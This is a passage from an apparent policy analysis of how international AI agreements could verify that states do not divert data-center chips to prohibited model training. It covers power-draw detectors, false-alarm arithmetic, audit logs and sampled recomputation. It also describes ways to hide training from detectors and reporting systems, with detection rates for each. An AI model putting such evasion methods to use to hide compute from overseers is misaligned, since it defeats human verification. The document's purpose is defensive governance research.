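The state may already have its model by the time anyone reveals the diversion, but it would still risk losing the use of the rest of its declared chips. Baker and colleagues list a temporary pause of data centers among the measures a verifier could demand if it found ambiguous signs of a violation. Pausing all ten sites would idle a million chips in response to a diversion of 50,000.

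### When training looks like inference

So far we have assumed that the diverted chips do pretraining, which is easy in principle to tell apart from inference because it updates the weights constantly. A growing share of modern training does not update the weights constantly.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task such as fixing a bug, and a program or a second model scores the attempt, which engineers call a rollout. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The weights stay fixed during a rollout, so the chips are running inference, much as they would for a customer's request. In pretraining, the data never change and most of the computation goes into learning from them. Reinforcement learning requires new rollouts after every update, because the old ones came from an earlier version of the model, according to the survey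 *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

Rollouts take up most of the work. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured real training jobs and found that rollouts took more than 95 percent of the time when the jobs allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or longer. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a small model to suggest approaches that help a larger, fixed model solve problems. A typical training step lasted 413 seconds, of which the larger model's answers took about 300, judging them about 85, and updating the small model's weights about ten. That setup is unusual and probably overstates the imbalance at a big developer. Beam is a better guide to industrial practice. Reflection AI ran its reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips doing inference for each chip that updated weights. This means roughly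 four fifths of the chips were doing inference in one of the largest openly described runs of this kind.

Two other methods have the same effect. With synthetic data, a strong model writes text for another model to learn from, and writing it is inference. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, and producing those outputs is also inference. Reflection AI used a form of distillation to merge several specialized versions of Beam into one. Scher and Thiergart warn that if producing synthetic data came to take up most of the computation in training, their bandwidth limits would do little to slow it, because that work needs no fast connection.

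This is a problem for an agreement that lets a state use its data centers "for inference only". If the 50,000 diverted chips do reinforcement learning in Beam's proportions, between about 7,800 and 10,200 of them update weights, and the other 40,000 or so run a model and record what it writes. If the rule bans only weight updates, the violation shrinks from 5 percent of the declared fleet to about 1 percent. That is still above the threshold of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set for a violation worth worrying about, but not by much.

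A workable permission would therefore have to say what may happen to a model's outputs as well as what the chips may compute. Dean and Larsen's proposal goes some way toward this by having companies log, for every inference job, whether its output feeds into training. In their example disclosure, about 2 percent of the computing power serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Those chips are doing inference for a paying user and also helping to train the next model. A verifier watching them could not tell whether their work contributes to training without knowing where the text goes afterwards, and auditing that is a much bigger job than watching chips.

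Prohibited training can also require little computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The extra reasoning training in o1 greatly improved results on hard science and mathematics questions, and likely used less than 10 percent as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining. The analysts think that using the same computation for more pretraining would have gained almost nothing. A state that added 10 percent in reasoning training to a lawful model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP would need its 50,000 chips for less than a week. Reasoning runs have grown a great deal since o1, so a competitive model today would need more than a week, but a cap on total FLOP still counts both kinds of training equally, even though reasoning training can improve a model much more per FLOP.

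A model can gain ability without more training if its operator uses more computation on each answer, for instance by sampling many attempts and keeping the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training with enough computation at the time of use. He reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A state permitted to run only inference would still have a great deal of computing to use this way.

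The blurring has a limit, though, because reinforcement learning and distillation both need a good model to start from. A state that enters the agreement without one has to pretrain it, and pretraining on this scale still needs tens of thousands of chips exchanging corrections for weeks. Diversion has therefore become much easier only for states that already had near-frontier models when they signed.

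### Whose data center it is

The calculations so far assume that the government and the data center's operator are working together. Two other arrangements are possible, and the cheater faces quite different problems in each of the three.

**The state uses its own firms.** Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, along with network traffic and power draw, for billing and catching fraud, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. When the company is helping the state cheat and can be ordered to change these records, they are worth little unless the verifier can check them against something else. The AI rules that Ansari reviews in the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on the computation figures that developers report, and none of these governments has an independent technical way to check them. The state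 still loses staff and customers, and a firm that sells abroad may lose its foreign business when the diversion comes to light.

**A tenant deceives its provider.** A company, perhaps acting for a government, rents chips from a cloud provider that is unaware of the plan. At $2 an hour per chip, the 66-day run costs the company $160 million in rent, and it displaces no other customers' work because the company is itself the customer. But the provider holds the billing records and has no reason to protect the company. Forlini reported that Anthropic, in a filing, warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it chips and also compete with it, may gain insight into how its business runs and how much computing it needs. A verifier would want the same kind of information. Providers would also have to establish who their customers are, as banks do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared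 eight proposals for international agreements and found such identity checks in only two.

If a violation turns up on rented chips, someone has to decide whether the tenant or the provider is to blame, and whether a government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and their host governments to report violations, since both can see what happens on the provider's machines sooner than an international body can. A provider or government that reports a violation is probably innocent, but if it should have noticed and stayed silent, the verifier can treat the silence as a sign that it was involved.

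**The state rents abroad.** A government could also rent chips in a country that never joined the agreement, where no one has to report anything. It would need no site or chips of its own, and its declared data centers would pass every inspection. Baker and colleagues give this as a reason every state that hosts large amounts of AI computing needs to take part, since a host outside the agreement could misuse its chips or rent them to a member. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only one restricts access to cloud computing in non-member countries, which seems a surprising gap. But renting is also risky for the cheater, because its most sensitive project would run on foreign-owned machines, and the provider could inspect it, leak it, or switch it off under pressure from another government.

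### Splitting a run across providers

A tenant might also spread one training run over several cloud accounts or providers so that each part looks too small to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the trick of breaking a large bank transfer into small ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an early study of how cloud companies could help regulators, says that a provider hosting all the parts can spot the pattern fairly easily because it sees the whole run. With several providers, none sees enough to spot it unless they share data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) agrees, and adds that training methods that exchange less data make splitting more attractive.

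Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could still detect it. Their plan needs providers to keep usage records, which they mostly do already, to know who their customers are, and to report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The central body would add up each customer's jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time, and ask for an inspection when the total looks like a large training run. To miss fewer violations, it would flag jobs well below the legal limit and accept some needless inspections. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, so there would be few reports to compare. The 2024 study estimated that a tenant would need more than ten providers to stay under the thresholds it considered. If both estimates are about right, there are too few capable providers for a tenant to do this.

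They tested the plan by reasoning through how a tenant might split a run, not by trying it on real cloud records. They identify one case in which it would fail. If the parts of a model could train almost independently and exchange almost no data, nothing in the records would connect them. As of 2025, nobody had demonstrated this kind of training at frontier scale.

The plan also depends on honest providers. Seferis and Fist see the main difficulty as political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on one reporting body. If they did, the reports would expose a tenant that hides from its provider, and probably a foreign government that rents through several front companies. But they would not expose a government that diverts chips inside its own cloud company, because that company would be filing the reports.

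## How well can outsiders recognize prohibited training in a declared data center?

To catch a government that diverts chips inside its own cloud company, the verifier needs evidence that the company can't alter. One source is workload classification, which uses power draw or similar signals to judge whether a chip is training a model, doing inference or doing something else. The signals reveal nothing about the model, the data or the customers' questions, so a state might accept this monitoring more readily than an inspection of its software.

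In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised training, and that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Researchers have since measured both. In the laboratory, their detectors caught nearly all ordinary training and most disguised training. False alarms are a bigger problem, because even a low rate per chip would produce a large number of them across a hundred thousand chips.

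### Why training leaves a physical trace

Inference only runs text forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running it forward once. A cheater can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

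A snapshot of a chip's activity isn't enough to tell training from other work, though, so a detector has to follow the activity over time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training jobs, chosen to be hard cases, on one type of chip. In 101 of them (35 percent), the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell inside the range typical of training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the most useful sign of training on a single chip is a brief drop in power draw during the weight update. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step.

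A second pattern appears when many chips train one model together. About once a second, they all pause computing at the same time to exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, rely on published measurements in which power falls by about 30 percent during each exchange. For 50,000 chips drawing 700 watts each, that would be a swing of about 10 MW every second. A single chip shows almost none of this swing. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent.

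The verifier can measure power in three places. Sensors built into the chips cost nothing extra, but the verifier has to rely on the operator's software to read them. A probe clamped around a chip's power cable can belong to the verifier, but someone has to install one at every chip. A meter where power enters the building is the easiest to install and guard, but it measures only the combined power use of everything inside.

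### What detectors catch in the laboratory

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second from the sensors built into recent Nvidia chips: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a data center chip, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Training made up 867 of the jobs and inference 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

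They then built a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote, to label each 30-second window of readings as training or not. It labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly, catching 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the others. Nearly half of the training jobs were disguised, but the detector's task was easier because it had learned from examples of the same disguises.

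Accuracy was also at least 99.4 percent when Rahman and Tajdari tested the detector on a type of chip they had left out of the examples. But the examples had to come from a good variety of other chips. A detector that had learned from a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data center chips.

Disguised training is a harder test for the detector. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and retrained the detector on them. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. To test it on new disguises, they left out one of 20 families of disguise at a time, retrained it on the rest and measured how often it caught the missing family.

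| Category of disguise | Families | Share caught when new to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard the chip works | 6 | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 98% |
| Imitating or alternating with other programs | 2 | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 2 | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with access to the detector | 2 | 43% and 87% |

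The average is 95.2 percent without the bottom row and 92.2 percent with it. Five of the 20 families fall below 90 percent. The low figures matter more than the average because a cheater would choose a disguise that works better than average. Those figures are 59 percent for an outsider and 43 percent for someone who has studied the detector.

The second case may be more likely than Rahman and Tajdari suggest. They treat it as a disaster in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the detector. But Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the monitoring equipment, and want its designs to be open, since no state will let a rival install secret devices in its data centers. If the same requirements applied to the software that interprets the readings, every party to the agreement would have a copy of the detector.

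The row for work spread over several chips is the most encouraging, because any prohibited run that matters needs thousands of chips. Chips that train together must exchange data in characteristic bursts, which gives the detector more information. But the largest machine in the experiments had eight chips, while the diversion in the earlier example uses 50,000.

Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current it drew, five seconds at a time, at about 10 million samples a second. Their 930 recordings of ordinary work covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their detector told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. At 38,000 samples a second the accuracy was still about 95 percent, so a verifier could probably use much simpler equipment.

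Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four categories of disguise, and tested their detector on each category after training it on the other three. It caught every recording in two categories and at least 99 percent in a third. Against the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into a large amount of inference, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Rahman and Tajdari's detector also did worst against this kind of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip from the weight update, which raised their detector's rate to at least 98 percent. They wrote that rule after seeing this disguise, so the 98 percent is weak evidence of how well the detector would do against a new one.

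Disguise also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At those rates, the 66-day run on 50,000 diverted chips would take 92 to 215 days, which would give the verifier more time to notice and add to the concealment penalty.

### Learning only what is permitted

Both of these detectors learned from labeled examples of training, so they may fail on kinds of training missing from those examples. A verifier could instead record what the permitted work looks like on the operator's chips and flag everything that differs from it. Scher and Thiergart proposed this idea, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it with a current probe on one H200.

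Kimpson recorded current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small model with 168 million weights. The detector learned from only three declared activities: reading customers' prompts, generating answers and idling. It examined a five-second window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared activities.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the detector found all of the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows in each of five categories of disguise, though it had not been trained on any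 of them.

These results are impressive but easier to achieve than they look. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the category that hurt detection most in the other two studies. Declared work also scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale of strangeness, which slightly overlaps the range of 0.66 to 0.71 for hidden training.

An alarm from this detector means the chip is doing something undeclared, but not necessarily training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. That is the right response if the operator has promised to declare everything. A data center that serves one company's models could perhaps keep such a promise, but a cloud provider whose customers run their own programs would find it much harder. Nobody has tested how long it would take to record thousands of permitted activities.

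Detectors that learn from examples of training also have trouble with unfamiliar permitted work. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and ran it on the new recordings. The version that had learned from disguised training labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The other version flagged only 2.4 percent of those windows but missed one of the three runs in which training ran alongside inference. The equipment may be partly responsible, since the rebuilt detector reached only about 91 percent accuracy on the original recordings. Still, the comparison suggests that teaching a detector to catch more disguises can make it misjudge ordinary work.

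### Why most alarms would be false

Rahman and Tajdari's published rates imply that about 54 percent of the windows in their tests were training, and that about 97 of every 100 alarms were real. In a data center whose operator usually complies, prohibited training would be rare, so a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Let *r* be the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of runs that are prohibited. The share of alarms that are real is

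P(prohibited | alarm) = *r b* / (*r b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is prohibited, and the verifier judges each run from a single window. Then

0.989 × 0.001 / (0.989 × 0.001 + 0.0306 × 0.999) ≈ 0.031

so about 3 alarms in 100 are real. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are prohibited and the detector flags 99 of them, but it also flags about 3,060 of the 99,900 permitted ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, roughly thirty times lower, with no loss of recall.

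False alarms add up under continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A declared data center with 100,000 such chips would produce about 8.8 million a day.

Kimpson's detector does much better, because it waits for several suspicious windows in a row. Yet one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours still comes to

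100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 270,000 alarms a day

If an inspector needed ten minutes to deal with each one, the verifier would have to employ about 5,600 inspectors for a single site.

Even that rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and did declared inference for only 28.5 minutes. The one alarm came while it was idle. There were none during inference, but such a short test is compatible with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy chips would produce about 15 million alarms a day. The true rate for a working data center could be almost anywhere below that limit, and a few hundred more hours of recording would narrow the range a great deal.

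### Requiring many chips to raise the alarm together

Since a serious violation takes thousands of chips, the verifier can ignore isolated alarms and act only when many chips trigger alarms at the same time.

To see how much this could help, divide the 100,000 chips into 1,000 groups of 100, and let a group raise an alarm only if Rahman and Tajdari's detector flags at least 20 of its chips in the same window. On average it would wrongly flag about three. If the errors on different chips are independent, the chance of a false group alarm in any one window is

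Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.0306ᵏ × 0.9694¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 20 to 100, ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

The site has 2.88 million group-windows a day, so it would have a false group alarm about once in 36 years. If a group were training under a disguise that the detector catches only 43 percent of the time, about 43 of its chips would be flagged in each window, almost certainly triggering the alarm. In theory, pooling results across chips therefore makes a weak detector very reliable.

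This result depends mostly on the independence assumption, which would often be false in a real data center. Chips in the same group tend to run the same program for the same customer. If that program looks like training, all 100 chips will be flagged together, as they would have been while reading prompts under the rebuilt detector in Kimpson's experiment. Suppose one group in 100 runs a permitted job of this kind each day. The verifier then gets ten false group alarms a day, and requiring 50 or 90 flagged chips instead of 20 would not remove any of them. Ten is far easier to handle than 270,000, but in each case inspectors would be wrongly questioning a real customer's work.

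Counting alarms across a whole country has the same problem. With a million declared chips and no cheating, the detector would flag about 30,600 chips in a typical window. If the state diverted 50,000 chips to undisguised training, the count would rise to about 78,500. That jump is too large to be random variation, but a new model or software update could also cause it by raising the false-alarm rate from 3 percent to 8 percent everywhere at once.

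Misses can also be correlated. A detection rate of 43 percent might mean that the detector catches each disguised chip a little under half the time, and then pooling results across chips works very well. But it might also mean that the detector always catches some versions of the disguise and never catches others, and then checking more chips that run a version it never catches would not help.

Kimpson and colleagues offer the best evidence, though it comes from simulation. They modeled a facility's total power draw as measured by one meter and tracked the once-a-second rhythm of training as it sped up and slowed down. With at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over the 288 windows in a day, a compliant site would still have about three false alarms.

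The new method deals with this by adding up the evidence over time and raising an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely for a compliant site. It gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of the windows, but the accumulated evidence exposed 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day.

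In the remaining 13 percent of simulated runs (25 of 200), the evidence did not build up at all, and this test would not have flagged them however long the verifier watched. In a small experiment on a real chip, a cheater hiding this well needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model, which would stretch the 66-day run to about 127 days. Nobody knows whether the increase would be the same for a frontier model.

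Several things could make a meter at the building's entrance less useful than the simulation suggests:

- *A small share of the power.* The simulated prohibited run usually drew 90 percent of the computing power at the site, and the smallest share tested was 20 percent. A state that diverted half the chips at one site would be within the tested range. One that diverted 5 percent at each of ten sites would be well outside it, so the verifier would want separate meters for each hall or row of machines.
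- *Permitted work with a similar rhythm.* Large batches of inference, servers that do nothing but read prompts, and some scientific programs may rise and fall in a regular cycle. So does the power management of some chips.
- *Permitted training.* If the agreement allows small training runs, these produce a rhythm as well, and the meter can't show whose it is or how large the run is.
- *Power smoothing.* Operators have good reasons to install batteries or similar equipment that evens out swings in demand, since the swings can disturb the grid. A meter on the chips' side of the equipment would still see them.

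None of the methods helps much when most of the prohibited work is inference, as in reinforcement learning, because a detector that labeled those chips as doing inference would be correct.

### Keeping the readings trustworthy

All the detection rates assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on this most, because the readings come from chips a cheating state owns. They list three protections the chips would need. The monitoring program must read the sensors by a route the operator can't alter. The chip must sign each reading, so that nobody can substitute old readings from permitted work. It must also block modified versions of the monitoring program.

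Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the protected route for readings does not exist yet, and the history of similar features is discouraging. Baker and colleagues describe cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading chipmakers. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting programs from a computer's owner. A flaw built into a chip often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion.

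New hardware would also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own computation, a related but more ambitious feature, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on methods that work on existing chips for most of a decade.

The problem is much smaller when a tenant is deceiving its cloud provider, because the provider controls the machines and can read the sensors itself. It could start using a detector like Rahman and Tajdari's now, but their experiments covered only Nvidia chips released since 2020 and did not include ordinary commercial inference with many users at once. A provider would therefore first want to measure the false-alarm rate on its own customers' workloads.

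If a state cheats through its own companies, the verifier needs sensors under the verifier's control. A probe outside the chip avoids the operator's software, which is the main argument for Gargiulo and Kulp's approach and for Kimpson's. It requires physical access, and probably a permanent presence at the site. Baker and colleagues estimate that close monitoring could take one device per chip, so a large fleet could require making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

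The host state will worry that the devices are there to spy or cause damage, and the verifier will worry that the host has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple designs that both sides have examined, keeping the devices off the internet, taking apart a random selection of them, and putting them in enclosures that show when someone has opened them. Ansari argues that this last property, tamper evidence, is the right standard for a treaty. A determined government can get past any seal, but it knows in advance that a broken one will give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

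Kimpson's method needs one more safeguard because it depends on a good recording of permitted work. Accidentally leaving a permitted activity out of the recording usually causes obvious false alarms. When idling was left out, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. But a badly made recording can also cause failures that are hard to notice. In one test, Kimpson set the alarm threshold using an activity that the detector had not learned, and the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. Including training in the recording can have the same effect.

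For this reason, inspectors would have to be present while the operator makes the recording, which would have to cover several days. When Kimpson used short recordings made in single sessions, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. Inspectors would also need to test the monitor periodically by running known training. One such test would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged 0.17 percent of ordinary training, while the working one flagged 100 percent. But ordinary training is the easiest kind to detect, and in some of Kimpson's trials a damaged monitor passed this test while missing training hidden alongside inference. The test runs therefore have to resemble the disguised training that inspectors are looking for.

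Even with reliable sensors, workload classification may show that 5,000 chips are training a model, but it can't show which model, on what data, or whether the agreement permits it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat classification as a supplement to stronger checks. After an alarm, inspectors would still have to ask the operator what the chips were doing and verify the answer.

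## Can all the work of a declared data center be accounted for?

When inspectors follow up an alarm, they need a way to test the operator's explanation. Compute accounting does this routinely for all the work in a data center, whether or not an alarm has gone off. The operator reports what every chip did, and the verifier checks that the reports are true and that together they account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done.

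### From a log to a check

Take the fleet from the earlier example, a million declared H100-equivalents that may do only inference. The accounting would have four steps:

1. *The operator commits to a log.* For each job, the log lists the chips, the start and end times, the model, the input and the output. The operator keeps the log and sends the verifier a hash of each entry, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. The verifier learns nothing about the customers, but the operator can no longer rewrite the entry unnoticed.
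2. *The verifier records network traffic.* Devices on the data center's cables, called network taps, hash the data that passes through. This gives the verifier a second record, which the operator did not write.
3. *Trusted machines recompute a random sample.* The verifier chooses log entries after it has the hashes. The operator feeds the full entries into the trusted machines, which check them against the hashes, run the declared model on the declared input and compare the result with the declared output. If the agreement allows some training, the machines can start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch of the run and compare the result with the next saved copy.
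4. *The verifier adds up the total.* A million chips have 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The logged work, plus the time when chips were really idle or broken, should come very close to that.

Suppose the state trains a forbidden model on 50,000 of the chips and logs the work as answers to customers. If it makes up the logged answers, the trusted machines will get different ones when they rerun the declared model. If it computes them, the chips have no time left for training. The state might still exaggerate how long the answers took, so the verifier should time the sampled jobs as well as compare their results.

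### How many jobs to recompute

Recomputing everything would take about as many trusted chips as the state has declared. A random sample is far cheaper, and the arithmetic is the same as for chips missing from a registry. If a fraction *f* of the logged jobs are false and the verifier picks *n* of them at random, then

P(at least one false job in the sample) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 1 percent of jobs false and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

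| Share of logged work that is false | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Because the formula does not depend on the size of the log, 300 samples work as well on a billion jobs as on a hundred thousand, and the effort of checking barely grows as data centers get bigger. A state that logged its 5 percent diversion as inference would be very likely to fail the first day's check, even if the verifier looked at only 60 jobs.

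The verifier has to sample log entries in proportion to their chip-hours, though, because a whole training run could be a single entry among millions of short ones. If an entry with a thousand times the chip-hours is a thousand times as likely to be drawn, *f* becomes the false share of the computing, which is what the verifier cares about.

The formula also assumes that recomputing a false job always exposes it. If recomputing exposes it only with probability *d*, the chance of catching the operator falls to 1 − (1 − *f d*)ⁿ. With *d* at one half, 300 samples give a 78 percent chance instead of 95, and the verifier needs about 600 samples to get back to 95 percent.

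Recomputing the samples takes little hardware if the log divides the work finely. Three hundred pieces of one chip-hour each take a few hundred chip-hours, which a hundred trusted chips could finish in an afternoon. Training is harder to check this way because thousands of chips share each step. A step that keeps 10,000 chips busy for six seconds uses about 17 chip-hours, and the hundred trusted chips would need at least ten minutes to repeat it.

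Even honest recomputation does not reproduce the original exactly. Chips round decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them, which can vary from run to run. The tiny differences occasionally change a word in the output. According to the online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current recomputation prototypes leave a mismatch of about 1 percent, which could let an undeclared model produce 1 percent of the output without arousing suspicion.

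One reader disagreed, since the ordinary mismatches are spread thinly over all the answers. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five mismatched ones. A different model would probably produce far more, perhaps 50 or 100, so a verifier who compares whole answers could easily tell the two cases apart. The 1 percent is therefore a problem mainly for a verifier who checks tokens one at a time. This argument seems right for a swapped model, but small changes to an otherwise honest answer might still go undetected. Operators could also remove most of the randomness by fixing the order of the calculations, and companies that have done so report little overhead, 5 percent in one case.

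### Work missing from the log

Suppose the state leaves the 50,000 chips out of the log. Every entry in the log is then true, so *f* is zero and the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, is zero for any number of samples. The verifier could recompute the entire log and find nothing wrong.

The only protection against this is the fourth step, the comparison with what the chips could have done. Unlike sampling, this step gets harder as the fleet grows, because the comparison has to be more exact. At 35 percent of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents can perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.9 percent of that. To rule out even one forbidden run a year, the verifier has to account for more than 99 percent of the chip-hours. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, 91 percent would be enough.

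The share of chips that are idle for legitimate reasons is much larger than 0.9 percent; in Dean and Larsen's example it was 7 percent. The verifier therefore can't accept an "idle" log entry without checking it. Inspectors can count the broken chips and seal the racks that have not started work. Spare chips that are switched on are harder to check, but a current sensor of the kind Kimpson tested could show whether a chip is really idle. If these checks confirmed idleness for five of the seven percentage points, the remaining 2 percent would be 20,000 chips, which would need about 165 days to pass the cap.

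It is also hard to work out how much the chips could have done. The number of chip-hours is easy to calculate, but the amount of useful work in each one varies. Reflection AI got about 14 percent of peak performance from its chips, and a well-tuned run might get 40. An operator who reports slow, inefficient jobs may therefore be telling the truth. Timing the sampled jobs on trusted machines reduces the uncertainty, but those machines may be a different kind from the operator's, and the comparison would have to be accurate to about 1 percent. I know of no published test that comes close to that accuracy.

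### Recording every job

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed design for such a system. It assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together, the verifier is trying to steal secrets, and both sides have the best hackers in the world.

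In this design, network taps hash the traffic of the monitored servers. Only the signed hashes leave the building, and the operator stores the traffic. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a sealed room of computers with no outside connection. Those computers recompute the work and release one answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether all the sampled jobs ran approved models.

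Neither side has to trust a chip the other side made. Each supplies its own simple devices for the critical steps, and the devices check each other's results. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are analog, such as the splitters that copy light from a cable. Cankaya does not rely on security features inside AI chips, which have a poor record, but he does rely on physical security. Cameras or guards would have to watch the installation continuously, and sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals that might carry secrets out.

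Cankaya wants the system to identify every forward pass, meaning each time a chip runs data through a model. Simpler proposals would check only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the ratio of training to inference. Cankaya expects these to be insufficient against a state that cheats in secret, because they give little information about whether the state is following rules that an agreement might contain, such as requiring approval of models before anyone uses them or banning uses like covert influence campaigns. For example, a data center could truthfully report that it does only inference while running a model that nobody approved.

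The ratio is also a poor guide to training, since reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference. Totals work best for enforcing a cap on FLOP, because the agreement limits the total. But the verifier can't test a total without testing the entries that make it up. So Cankaya's objection seems sound, although it is less clear that a verifier needs evidence on every forward pass to enforce a simple cap. He asks his readers whether he is attempting too much.

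Recording everything also means recording many innocent errors. A hash may fail to match because of a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one honest job in a thousand fails its check for such a reason, a verifier who samples 300 jobs a day will see at least one failure on about 26 percent of days, even if the state is entirely honest. Cankaya warns that treating each failure as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while ignoring them would give a cheater an excuse. He wants a period of testing to learn the usual causes, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether a failure was an error or the operator's fault. Repeating the failed job would be an obvious first step, since a bit flip should not happen twice in the same place.

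Taps see only what travels over a cable, so the design adds other checks, including one on what the chips hold in memory.

Cankaya has not built the retrofit, but he wants it to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $3 billion, or ideally less than $300 million. He also wants it ready in weeks or months, using existing parts.

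### What a company could disclose

Some totals are already public. Anthropic's stock market filing breaks down its $8.9 billion computing bill for half a year. Most of the money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Such figures are far too coarse to reveal a violation, because the 66-day run on 50,000 chips would cost about $160 million, or 1.8 percent of that bill.

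In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a much more detailed version of such disclosures, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would log every job's owner, chip type, duration and data, plus the model for inference jobs. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they make the company's models more capable. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the split, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects judged not to make its models more capable. An outside auditor would verify all this.

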